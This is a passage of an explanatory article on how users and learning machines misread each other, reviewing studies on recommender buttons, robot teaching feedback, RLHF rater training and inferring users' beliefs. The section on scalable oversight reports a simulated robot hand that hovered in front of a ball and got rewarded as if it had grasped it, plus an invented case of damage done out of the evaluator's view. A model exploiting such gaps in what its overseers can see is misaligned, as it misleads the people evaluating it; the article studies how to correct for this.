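| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

In an accompanying survey of 2,758 people, 39.3% felt that YouTube's controls had no effect at all, according to DataEthics.eu. Mozilla comments that they were right. That is nearly true of "Dislike", but a user who thinks "Don't recommend channel" does nothing is giving up a control that would remove two-fifths of the recommendations she doesn't want. The volunteers had chosen to take part in a study of YouTube's recommendations, so they may not be typical users. The figures also date from 2022, and YouTube may have changed the buttons since, so the percentages may no longer hold.

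It is also hard for users to learn what a weak button does. If 88 of every 100 unwanted videos keep coming, a user can't easily tell whether her click had a small effect, a slow one or none. Mozilla found that many people proceeded by trial and error, while others gave up on the buttons and changed what they watched. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* describes people who used a second account or avoided certain videos so that they wouldn't be shown more of them. A button that barely works may therefore also make the recommender's other data less accurate, because it gives people a reason to hide their tastes.

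### Repair and lock-in

Adapting to each other can clear up a misunderstanding or make it permanent. It works best when mistakes are frequent and easy to see, as they were after the researchers changed the monkey's decoder, and when the two sides don't both correct the whole error. A machine can help by allowing for the user's learning as well as its own. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations in which a decoder that did this improved the pair's performance. Taking turns is a cruder solution. If the person and the machine in the first example each corrected the whole gap but never in the same round, whichever went first would close it.

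A user and a machine can perform well together without either understanding the other. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a cursor drifts to the left, and so always aims 3 cm too far to the right. An adaptive decoder learns to shift the cursor 3 cm to the left. The cursor now lands on the target every time, which seems to confirm her belief. She starts missing only when she uses another computer or somebody resets the decoder, and then the machine seems to be at fault. Golub and colleagues suggest doing this deliberately, by using a monkey's internal model of the cursor as the decoder. This might well improve the monkey's control, but it would do so by making the monkey's mistaken model true.

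A false belief can also last because the user avoids whatever would disprove it. Shaheen and colleagues had this worry about cautious users who keep a robot off ground that is safe. The woman who likes tractor videos could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the company has changed its algorithm so that one view now brings four more videos, but she still expects ten. Watching would leave her one point better off, but she thinks it would leave her two points worse off. She keeps skipping, so she never finds out that the consequences are now milder. The recommender counts every skip as further evidence that tractors bore her and eventually stops offering the videos.

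Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each side holds a false belief, acts sensibly on it, and never sees anything that contradicts it. More of the same data won't correct these beliefs. She would have to watch a tractor video despite her expectations, or the recommender would have to keep offering them despite its predictions. Watching while logged out, as some people in the Mozilla study did, would let her enjoy the video without affecting her recommendations, but it would leave both false beliefs in place.

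## Correcting the user's model of the machine

Designers have tried four ways of helping people to understand a machine that learns from them, or at least to teach it better.

| Remedy | What the user gets | What she puts in |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the learner's current guess | The answer the machine would give now | Nothing extra, but she has to recognise the sign |
| Comparing intention with result | A score for how well the two match | A typed statement of what she meant, every round |
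| Explaining and instructing | A lesson on how the machine works, or on how to answer it | About 15 minutes |
| Practising together | A turn in the machine's role | Time in both roles |

Most studies of these remedies first check whether people teach better. Better teaching is weak evidence of a better mental model, because the people who followed Cakmak and Thomaz's instructions for teaching a program about faces didn't need to know why the instructions worked. Conversely, someone may discover that a robot can't detect shapes and still have no way of teaching it a rule about shapes. A more direct test is to ask the user what the machine knows, or what it will do next, and compare her answer with the truth.

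### Looking at the wrong bin

Human pupils nod, fidget and look confused, which helps a teacher judge how well they understand. A robot watching a demonstration usually gives no such signs. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, by Huang and colleagues, describes a robot that shows its predictions with its gaze. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it expects her to put it. She can see its prediction before she shows it the right bin, without interrupting the lesson to test it.

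To choose where to look, the robot combines the predictions of all the sorting rules it is considering:

chance of a bin = sum over rules of (belief in the rule × chance of that bin under the rule)

It looks at the most probable bin, and turns its head faster the more probable that bin is.

Suppose the robot considers only two rules, "nearest bin" with 70% probability and "bin of the same shape" with 30%. Under each rule, the object has a 90% chance of going in the bin that the rule picks and a 5% chance of going in each of the other two. The teacher picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3. The chance of bin 1 is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.05), or about 65%, so the robot looks at bin 1. When she puts the object in bin 3, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the shape rule from 30% to 89%. With the next object of this kind, the robot looks at the bin with the matching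 shape, and she can move on to something else.

Huang and colleagues first tried the idea on simulated teachers, with three bins and 50 objects. The teachers were wrong about the learner in one of three ways:

- **Prior:** the learner started with a strong leaning towards some other rule.
- **Features:** the learner ignored one of the three features that determined where objects belonged.
- **Generalisation:** the learner worked out a separate rule for each bin, when the task called for one rule about how objects and bins match.

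Feedback improved teaching only when the mismatch was in the prior. In the other two cases, no example could have taught the learner the task. Feedback still helped there, because teachers without it thought the learner was doing much better than it was and so had no reason to stop.

The most sophisticated of these simulated teachers identified which kind of learner it was teaching. But the researchers had given it a short list of possible learners that included the correct one, which they admit may be a strong assumption. A real teacher who has never imagined a robot that ignores shape can't reach that explanation by ruling out others.

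### Eighty-seven teachers and a PR2

In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects arranged in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring in the bin of the same shape. When feedback was on, the learner moved towards its best guess and announced it before the object went into the correct bin. Afterwards, participants rated how well the learner had understood each rule. The researchers subtracted the learner's actual performance from the rating, so a result of zero meant that the participant had judged it correctly.

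| The learner | Teacher's final judgement of it, with feedback | What it learned, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Had no initial leaning | More accurate | No clear change |
| Leaned strongly towards the nearest bin | No clear change | More |
| Could not use shape | More accurate about the shape rule | Less |

People taught better in only one of the three cases, and in that case their final judgement of the learner did not clearly improve. In the other two, their judgement improved, but the learner gained nothing or did worse. So in this experiment, measuring only one of these outcomes would not have shown whether the other had improved.

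Despite the result in the middle row, people must have noticed the problem during the lesson, because they saw the learner guess the nearest bin for outer-ring objects and responded by showing it more of those objects. By the end, they may have had little left to misjudge. In the bottom row, people also gave more outer-ring examples and kept going until they realised that the learner couldn't learn the rule. They ended up better informed, but their answers suggest that they were less happy to teach it again.

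All participants taught first without feedback and then with it, because what they learned from the feedback would have carried over into a later lesson without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice, although participants had a trial run and a quiz beforehand. Nobody taught again after the feedback was removed, so the experiment can't show whether people had learned something lasting about the learner or were reacting to each guess as it appeared.

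The second study used a real robot, a PR2, with 17 students. The robot favoured the nearest bin and gave feedback only by turning its head. The researchers deliberately didn't explain the head movements. Nine students worked out that the robot was looking where it thought the object should go. The rest thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or mistook a glance down at the bin in front of it for a nod.

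The nine who understood the feedback chose more outer-ring objects when they had it, and the robot learned more. Their judgement of the robot also improved, though only for the inner-ring rule. None of this happened with the other eight, who misread the head movements, but they still reported that the movements made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Users can therefore find such a display helpful even when they misread it, which is a problem for evaluations that rely on asking users whether it helps.

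The comparison between the nine and the eight is only suggestive, because there were so few people and they were not assigned at random to understand the signal. The nine may simply have been more attentive teachers. An obvious improvement would be to tell people what the gaze means, which would take one sentence. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned at different speeds. In the online study, too, showing the learner's confidence through its speed made no clear difference to how well people taught.

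### Showing surprise instead of a guess

A robot that learns by trial and error can show where events differed from its predictions. *Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025) tested such a display with 12 people giving a robot demonstrations. The display used the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between an old score and a new estimate. Hilpert and colleagues proposed displaying the same sort of gap as "Insight".

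Without the display, people tended to demonstrate where the robot failed, but with it they switched to where its predictions were least accurate. The researchers then compared the two strategies in simulation and found that the variety and spread of the demonstrations affected learning.

The display clearly affected what people did, at least in this small group, but people can follow a marker on a screen without any theory of what it means. The display could also mislead them. If a robot has fallen at the same corner a hundred times and now predicts the fall accurately, the display will show nothing there. A teacher who follows the display will go elsewhere, even though watching the robot fall would show that it needs help at that corner.

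### Scoring what the teacher meant

A gaze or a marker shows the teacher something about the robot and leaves her to compare it with what she intended. The puzzle experiment by Richter and colleagues, in which people taught a virtual robot with three tokens at a time and typed their intention in up to ten words, makes that comparison for her. A language model matched the words to a list of concepts that the robot could learn. A separate "supervisor" on the screen then gave feedback based on a mismatch score:

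mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned ÷ concepts learned)

The score was 1 if the robot learned nothing. A teacher who meant to convey "unique colours" and did exactly that scored a perfect 0.

The formula doesn't fit the paper's example of the teacher who wanted to convey both shapes and colours but taught only the colours. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, but the robot learned one concept, which the teacher had intended, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. It leaves out the shapes, which she intended but the robot didn't learn. Dividing by the number of concepts that were either intended or learned would give 0.5.

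The formula as printed rewards vagueness, because someone who typed "all the colours, shapes and sizes" every time could get a perfect score whenever the robot learned anything. It is unclear whether the software in the experiment used the printed formula or the calculation behind the example.

The 150 participants each had up to 25 rounds. A third of them got feedback based on the mismatch score, a third heard only whether the robot had learned something in the last round, and a third heard nothing from the supervisor. Everyone typed their intentions and, after every fifth round, saw the robot attempt the puzzle.

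| Feedback | Concepts taught, out of 13 | "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 10.52 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned | 9.54 | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 |

The group with the mismatch score clearly taught more than the group with no feedback. The evidence that it also taught more than the group with plain performance feedback is much weaker. Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and the result just reached the usual threshold (t = 1.66, p < 0.05). A two-sided test of the same data gives p ≈ 0.10. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, large enough to be useful if it is real.

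Participants' own ratings do not suggest that they understood the robot any better. The group that taught most rated its own understanding lowest, though the differences are small. It was also less sure than the performance group how the supervisor's score worked (1.78 against 2.24) and rated the feedback as less helpful (1.94 against 2.28). All three groups reported high frustration, averaging above 4 out of 5.

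Self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding, as the PR2 study showed. People who discover they were wrong may rate themselves lower because they have learned something. But this experiment offers no better measure. Richter and colleagues argue that the group's faster progress shows it understood the robot better, but they acknowledge finding no improvement in explicit understanding.

They also point out that after positive feedback, 54% of the mismatch group taught the robot something in the next round, compared with 47% of the performance group. The comparison is not quite fair, because the performance group also got positive feedback for lucky successes, while the mismatch group got it mainly when teachers had achieved what they meant to. Those teachers were probably more likely to succeed again.

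A simpler explanation is that the score stopped people from pursuing bad strategies. Someone who tries to teach "large" and accidentally teaches "small" gets praise if the system only checks whether the robot learned something. With the mismatch score, she gets no praise, so she tries something else. She can improve this way without working out that the robot responds to what the three tokens have in common or to how they all differ.

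The score may also have been hard to learn from. In the paper, the feedback depends on a running average of all rounds so far. After 20 rounds with an average of 0.5, a perfect round lowers the average only to 0.48, so a teacher who had just had the right idea would hardly see the score change.

### Fifteen minutes on how it works

Someone can also tell the user how the machine works. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested this with AuPair, an internet radio service they built for the study. Users started a station by naming an artist and then adjusted it, for example by rating songs, asking for something more energetic or ruling out the 1980s. The 62 participants, only one of whom had any background in computer science, used it for five days.

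Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to the controls. A random half then had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, such as how AuPair determined that two artists were similar, where its descriptive words came from and what it could detect in a recording. The researchers chose this material by going through everything a user could do and describing how the recommender would respond. Kieras thought this kind of practical knowledge was useful.

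Unlike most researchers in this area, Kulesza and colleagues gave people a test. Each of six questions described a goal, such as getting more music by artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would achieve it best. Participants also said how many of the answers they could rule out. The score was:

soundness = sum over questions of (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × confidence from 1 to 4

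The total ranges from −24 to +24. Someone who gets four questions right with a confidence of 3 and two wrong with a confidence of 4 scores 12 − 8 = 4. Confident mistakes lower the score heavily, which seems right for a test of mental models because a user who is sure of a false belief will act on it.

The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days. The result was almost the same when the researchers ignored confidence. Because the researchers assigned the lesson at random, this is good evidence that 15 minutes of explanation can improve a mental model for at least a few days. The gaze and mismatch studies offer no comparable evidence, because they measured people while the help was still there or just after.

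Neither group's average changed clearly between the two tests. Using the recommender for several days and watching it respond did not, on average, teach people how it worked. The lesson also took place under favourable conditions, with a researcher in the room, slides and hands-on practice. A help page would presumably achieve less, since users might not read it.

Kulesza and colleagues also found that the people whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. The other studies lack this kind of link between understanding and teaching, but improvement was not randomly assigned. A person who enjoys adjusting her station may learn more about it and end up with music she likes, without the first causing the second. A large rise doesn't necessarily mean a good model, either. Someone whose score goes from −10 to 0 has improved more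 than someone who stays at 15, but still knows much less.

### Which examples to show, and in what order

Watching the machine can explain it to the user without words, but somebody has to decide what she should see. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022) reviewed 35 papers on teaching robots and compared them with two theories of how people learn concepts.

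According to *analogical transfer theory*, people understand an unfamiliar thing by matching it to a familiar one. If a designer doesn't supply a comparison, users will come up with their own. Pedestrians will expect a delivery robot that looks like a car to move like one, so if its wheels also let it slide sideways, they will find its movements hard to predict.

According to the *variation theory of learning*, people notice a feature only when they have seen it change while other things stay the same. It recommends four steps. For a cleaning robot with an adjustable level of caution, they might look like this:

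1. **Repetition:** watch the robot cross the same room several times at the same setting.
2. **Contrast:** change only the caution setting, in the same room.
3. **Generalisation:** keep the new setting and change the room.
4. **Fusion:** change both, as happens in real use.

Someone who goes straight to the fourth step can't tell whether the robot slowed down because of the setting or because of the furniture. Booth and colleagues note that many systems ask for feedback on a single performance, when the user has had no chance to see what varies. A bad example can also do lasting harm, because people's judgements of a robot tend to stay close to their first impressions. In the experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, seeing a car drive well or crash changed the kind of driving people preferred.

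The review bases its argument on research on classrooms and psychology laboratories, and it includes no tests with robots. MIT's *How to help humans understand robots*, an article about the work, reports that Booth planned to rebuild some of the earlier experiments to find out whether the theories help. In the article, she advises that people "need to see negative examples to understand what the robot is not" and adds that researchers very rarely show them any.

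The four steps are harder to apply to a machine that learns, because it may learn something between the first performance and the second, so even repetition isn't guaranteed. The designer could avoid this by using saved copies. With such a machine, the most useful contrast might be between two copies that start out identical and receive different signals. If the woman who expected her thermostat to average its settings could see one copy that had received 20 and another that had received 22, she would find out immediately that it adopts the latest one.

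### Training people to suit the algorithm

The lessons so far are meant to correct the user's picture of the machine. A designer can also leave that picture alone and ask the user to give the signals the machine is built to interpret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this by having people compare short clips of a delivery vehicle. They wanted people to choose either by partial return, the points collected within the clip, or by regret, how far the clip fell short of the best possible play.

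They tried three methods:

- **Figures on the screen:** each clip came with its partial return or its regret, already worked out.
- **A lesson:** people learned to calculate the figure, practised with corrections and then made their choices unaided.
- **A different question:** instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

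The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with the intended model, first for people without such help and then for people with it.

| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Lesson, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Lesson, then a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

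The figures on the screen had a large effect, but a company could not use them, because calculating them requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. The lesson is more practical, and it worked for both models when people chose within the task they had trained on. When they moved to a new task, with a spaceship and different rewards, the lesson in partial return still worked, but the lesson in regret had no effect.

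Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired. Calculating partial return only requires adding up what happened, while calculating regret also requires working out the best that could still happen. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group found it harder than the partial return group to stay focused in the new task (2.4 against 1.2) and felt less able to calculate regret than the other group felt to calculate partial return (4.6 against 6.0). The regret group also had less room to improve, because people given no lesson already chose in line with regret 73% of the time.

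Rewording the question is the easiest method, but it had the smallest effect. It raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points and had no clear effect on agreement with regret. Its effects are also hard to predict. In a version of the task that involved chance, one question was meant to make people judge each clip by its outcome, including luck. Instead, their choices moved significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions.

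The groups behind these percentages were small, with about 40 people each in the study of on-screen figures and only nine or ten in the others, where each person made about 50 choices. The statistical tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual participants could affect a result more than the p-values suggest. The researchers also discarded data from 19 of the 49 people in the first lesson experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment because they failed checks of attention or understanding. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and ordinary raters may respond differently. The hourly pay rates imply that the lesson roughly doubled the length of a session, from 15 minutes to 30.

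More agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward function. After the lesson in partial return on the original task, the learned reward functions still often led to poor driving. This was probably because most of the clips were the same length, which causes the problem with partial return described earlier. In the new task, the reward functions improved after both lessons, even though the lesson in regret had not changed how well people's choices fitted the model.

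A participant in this study can become a better teacher, by the algorithm's standard, without learning anything about the algorithm. She has learned a rule for answering, which she may not agree with. In the original task, people trained on partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, while people trained on regret gave their own rule 6.3. People thus find the partial return rule easier to follow but less convincing, and with reason, since following it means ignoring where a clip is heading.

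### Changing places

In all these methods, the user stays in the role of teacher. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) proposed *cross-training*, in which a human and a robot that share a task swap roles.

Suppose a woman hands dishes to a robot, which loads them into a dishwasher. When they swap roles, she loads the dishes the way she wants the robot to, and the robot hands them to her in the order it predicts she would use. If it passes the glasses first but she always starts with the plates, she learns that its model of her habits is wrong. She may also learn that her usual order makes loading awkward. She can learn both things without an explanation from the robot and without putting her own intentions into words.

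But she still has her own eyes and hands when she takes the robot's role, so she won't notice that its gripper can't hold a wet glass or that its camera can't tell a clean plate from a dirty one. She might even become more confident that the job is easy. Swapping roles should be best at revealing what each partner expects of the other and worst at revealing differences in how they perceive and learn. Those differences caused much of the trouble in the earlier experiments with pandas and toy blocks.

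The robot is also learning during the exchange. If the pair loads the dishwasher faster afterwards, the user may understand the robot better, the robot may have a better model of her, or both may just have had more practice. To find out which, a researcher could stop the robot halfway through a load and ask the user where it will put the next plate.

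## Correcting the machine's model of the user

Teaching the user about the machine takes her time, and she may forget the lesson or never read it. A designer can instead leave her alone and change what the program assumes about her. In the original thermostat calculation, each setting of 26 °C was evidence about one unknown, the temperature she wanted, and two mornings were enough to reach a confident wrong answer. A program can also treat her beliefs as unknown, and look for combinations of goal and belief that would explain what she did:

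P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(first action | goal, belief) × P(second action | goal, belief) × …

The program updates as before, but now keeps a separate weight for each combination. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses the same kind of weighting. Its general formula allows beliefs to change between steps, but the paper's calculation assumes that the person knows the true state of her surroundings.

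### A thermostat with two unknowns

Suppose the thermostat's program gives even odds that the user thinks higher settings heat faster. If she believes this, she sets the thermostat to 26 with probability 0.9 even when she wants 20. The other figures stay the same.

| Explanation | Starting weight | Chance of setting 26 | Share after one morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 20, thinks higher is faster | 0.45 | 0.9 | 78% |
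| Wants 20, knows it isn't | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Wants 26 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 17% |

After one morning, the belief in "wants 26" rises to 17%, compared with 67% in the original program. It never passes 18.2%, however often she repeats the setting. Repetition soon eliminates the middle row, but the other two explanations predict a setting of 26 equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at 0.45 to 0.10.

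On Saturday she is at home when the kitchen reaches 20, and she turns the dial down to 20. Suppose the probability of her doing this is 0.9 if she wants 20 and 0.05 if she wants 26. Both programs can use these figures.

| Belief in "wants 26" | Original program | Program that allows for her belief |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one morning at 26 | 67% | 17% |
| After five mornings | over 99.99% | 18.2% |
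| After turning down to 20 on Saturday | 99.99% | 1.2% |

The original program barely changes its estimate, because one turn-down cancels only one of the five mornings. For the other program, the Saturday adjustment is a different kind of evidence, because it distinguishes between two explanations that the mornings could not.

This caution has a drawback for a user who actually wants 26, because setting the dial to 26 every morning will never be enough to show the program that she does. Leaving the dial alone as the room passes 20 is stronger evidence. On the same figures, doing so once raises the program's estimate of the probability that she wants 26 from 18% to 68%, and doing so twice raises it to 95%. But this is evidence only if she was at home and could have turned the dial down.

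The ceiling of 18.2% also depends on the even odds, which the designer chose. Kempton roughly estimated that a quarter to a half of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. If the designer assumed a quarter, the ceiling would be 31%. At one user in 20, it would be 69%, and the thermostat would start heating to 26. Observing more mornings can't correct the designer's guess, because they contain no information about it.

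### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

A program can learn what a user believes by recording how she pursues a known goal. Suppose the thermostat prompts her to get the kitchen to exactly 20 as fast as she can, and she sets 26. With the figures above, this raises the probability that she thinks a higher setting heats the room faster from 50% to 95%. After that, the thermostat's estimate of the probability that she wants 26 would never rise above about 10.5%, however many mornings she chose that setting.

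Reddy and colleagues built a general method on this idea. It keeps the usual formula for noisy choice, but supposes that people value an action by where they expect it to lead:

value of an action = reward + γ × value of the situation she expects next

When the program is given the reward, it only has to infer how the user expects the world to work. It searches for rules of the world under which her actions would have been close to the best available. Golub and colleagues used a similar search to find the decoder their monkeys seemed to expect, and this version also works for more complicated systems.

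The method needs tasks with different targets. If a user only ever has to reach one spot, anything she does is consistent with a belief that every button leads there. The program must also have an accurate model of how the world works, and the method assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same. Reddy and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive.

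They first tried the method on simulated users. One moved a point around a screen as if the arrow keys set its speed and it had no inertia, when the keys really controlled its acceleration. The program recovered this false belief. The user in the earlier simulation, whose goal standard methods failed to recover, was wrong about which way each key moved her. A standard method recovered her goal once it used the beliefs that the program had learned from known tasks. A program that tried to learn her goal and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than the one that learned her beliefs first.

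Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the order varied between players. The program found from unassisted play on nine landing sites that people acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help, it calculated where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that result in the real one.

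With the program's help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and their agreement that they intuitively understood the game's physics rose from 4.58 to 6.00. Nobody had taught them the physics, but the program had made the game behave more as they seemed to expect.

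The help clearly worked, but its success is weaker evidence that the program had discovered what people believed. Nobody asked the players how fast they thought the game ran. The help also lowered the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may instead know the real physics but plan with something simpler because they can't plan with the real physics quickly enough. The same help could work in either case, but explaining the physics would only help a player who had it wrong.

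### Inferring goals and beliefs together from ratings

Gong and Zhang (2020) do not rely on known tasks in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids hardwood floors because its wheels slip on them. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room. If she thinks it is meant to clean one room at a time, she may give it a high rating when it is stuck in one.

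Their method, GeReL, assumes that the user imagines how the robot should behave, given her goal and what she thinks it can do. She then rates the robot by how well it matches:

rating = highest possible rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability that the imagined robot would have taken the action the real one took. If a clip contains two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, a user rating on a five-point scale gives it 5 × √0.36 = 3. GeReL adjusts its estimates of the user's goal and beliefs together until they account for her ratings.

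Gong and Zhang tested the method on simulated users of a robot in a grid with one good corner and one bad one. Some users thought up and down were reversed, and others were wrong about all four directions. The table shows the distance between each method's estimates and the truth, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Error in goal, up and down reversed | Error in beliefs | Error in goal, all directions wrong | Error in beliefs |
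|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| An earlier joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

When up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed the user's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of what the user wanted. GeReL found the right pattern and about halved the error in the goal, but the remaining error was substantial. The simulated users also rated the robot exactly as GeReL assumes users do.

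In a test with people, Gong and Zhang used a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can carry an umbrella, which keeps it dry but makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, but both robots behaved identically in the seven demonstrations that participants rated. Each group had 12 people after the researchers removed careless responses.

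Before giving ratings, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The humanoid group thought an umbrella more likely to cause a spill than the wheeled group did (3.58 against 2.92), although the researchers had designed the task so that it was more likely to cause one with the wheeled robot. The humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). GeReL inferred both differences from the ratings, but the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

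This is an encouraging but small test. GeReL had to get the direction of two differences right, and random guessing would do that one time in four. The study also didn't test whether GeReL's inferences were right for any individual, and two short questions had already provided the information GeReL was used to infer.

Once a program has estimated the user's false belief, Gong and Zhang suggest either telling her about it or having the robot behave as she expects when it can. According to Shaheen and colleagues, Gong and Zhang later showed that a substitute reward function can capture the mismatch for a robot that plans to match the user's expectations.

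### What a clip reveals about goals

As in their treasure example, Marklund and Van Roy need only V, the future reward the user expects from the end of a clip. They don't try to find out what rules she has in mind. If two clips end on the same square of a lawn and the robot crosses a flower bed in only one of them, V is the same for both and cancels out, so her choice between them can depend only on what happened on the way.

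The proof that this separation works in general relies on two assumptions. One is that a reward function can express the user's preferences about entire futures. The other is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines beginning with that clip. She may be quite wrong about this future, but she must imagine the same rules and the same robot behaviour after every clip, and the effect of where a clip ends must eventually wear off. If both assumptions hold, some combination of a reward function and V reproduces all her choices, and in any such combination the reward function expresses her real goals.

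They also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong kind of user. The table shows whether a learner that knows the true rules could infer the user's goals from an unlimited number of her choices.

| What the user judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quality of each decision, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
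| Quality of each decision, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward within the clip plus expected future | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return succeeds wherever either of the others does. It fails for someone who judges each move by where she thinks it leads, even when the clip shows it leading somewhere else. Marklund and Van Roy had no human participants, so they can't say how many people choose like this.

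Expectations about the future can also obscure the evidence about goals. When the researchers gave these expectations two, four or eight times as much weight in a simulated user's choices, learning slowed considerably. Showing the user clips that end in the same place helped most in these cases.

The method depends on the user seeing what happened. A demonstration may show only what someone tried to do, but a clip also shows the result, so the user can judge whether it met her goal. If the clip doesn't show something important, or she misreads it, her choices will mislead the learner in a way that V was not designed to handle.

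### When an evaluator is wrong about what happened

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recall an early experiment in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. If the learning system had a model of what the evaluators believed they saw, it could attribute that feedback to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

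In their theory, the evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each a weight:

true value = sum over features of (weight × how far the feature is really present)

feedback = sum over features of (weight × how far she believes it is present)

The learner knows the features, what really happened, what she believes happened and the score she gave. It doesn't know the weights. This invented example adds a table that the hand can scratch:

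| What really happens | What she believes | Her score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | A grasp | 10 | 10 |
| The hand stops in front of the ball | A grasp | 10 | 0 |
| The hand grasps the ball and visibly scratches the table | A grasp and a scratch | 4 | 4 |
| The hand scratches the table out of view | Nothing | 0 | −6 |

The user's scores show that a grasp is worth 10 to her and a scratch −6. The learner can then correct her scores for the two events she misjudged. Her mistakes do no harm here because the learner's model of her includes them.

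Without the third row, she would never believe she had seen a scratch, and the scratch's weight could be anything. Lang and Forré define the remaining *ambiguity* as all the differences in true value that could arise from changing the weights without changing any of her feedback. If there are none, they call the model of her beliefs *complete*, and the learner can recover the true values.

They prove that a model is complete if the learner can build every combination of features that might really occur by adding and subtracting combinations she believes in at some point. A scratch on its own, for example, is "a grasp and a scratch" minus "a grasp". If she always believed that the two came together, her scores would reveal only the sum of their weights. Knowing something about the weights in advance, such as that mirror-image behaviours are equally good, can reduce the ambiguity further.

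Knowing what the evaluator believes is difficult. A model of her beliefs with a single feature called "goodness" would always fit, but specifying it would require already knowing her values, so a belief model is useful only if it is easier to find than the values themselves. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but they show that a looser model is enough if it is complete and can represent every set of values and feedback that the exact one allows. They propose building one from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on broad data, by using its internal features in place of the evaluator's. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. Its main results also assume that the evaluator can give exact scores to what she sees, although an appendix covers choices instead of scores.

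### Any goal can explain any behaviour

All these methods assume something about how people get from goals and beliefs to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why they have to. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, errors and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. The woman who sets 26 every morning might:

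- want 20 and have a false belief about heating
- want 26 and choose well
- want anything but 26 and always choose what suits her least
- want nothing in particular and set 26 regardless

More observation doesn't help, even if the observer knows what the user would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that behaves the same way whatever the goal. The program could learn from the user turning the heating down on Saturday only because it assumed that people tend to do that when they have what they want.

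The natural preference for the simplest explanation can favour absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. The explanation that a person wants to do whatever she does requires little more than a record of her behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which all her wants are reversed and her planner pursues the reverse of what she wants.

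They argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is a conjecture, while the mathematical results rely on a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write.

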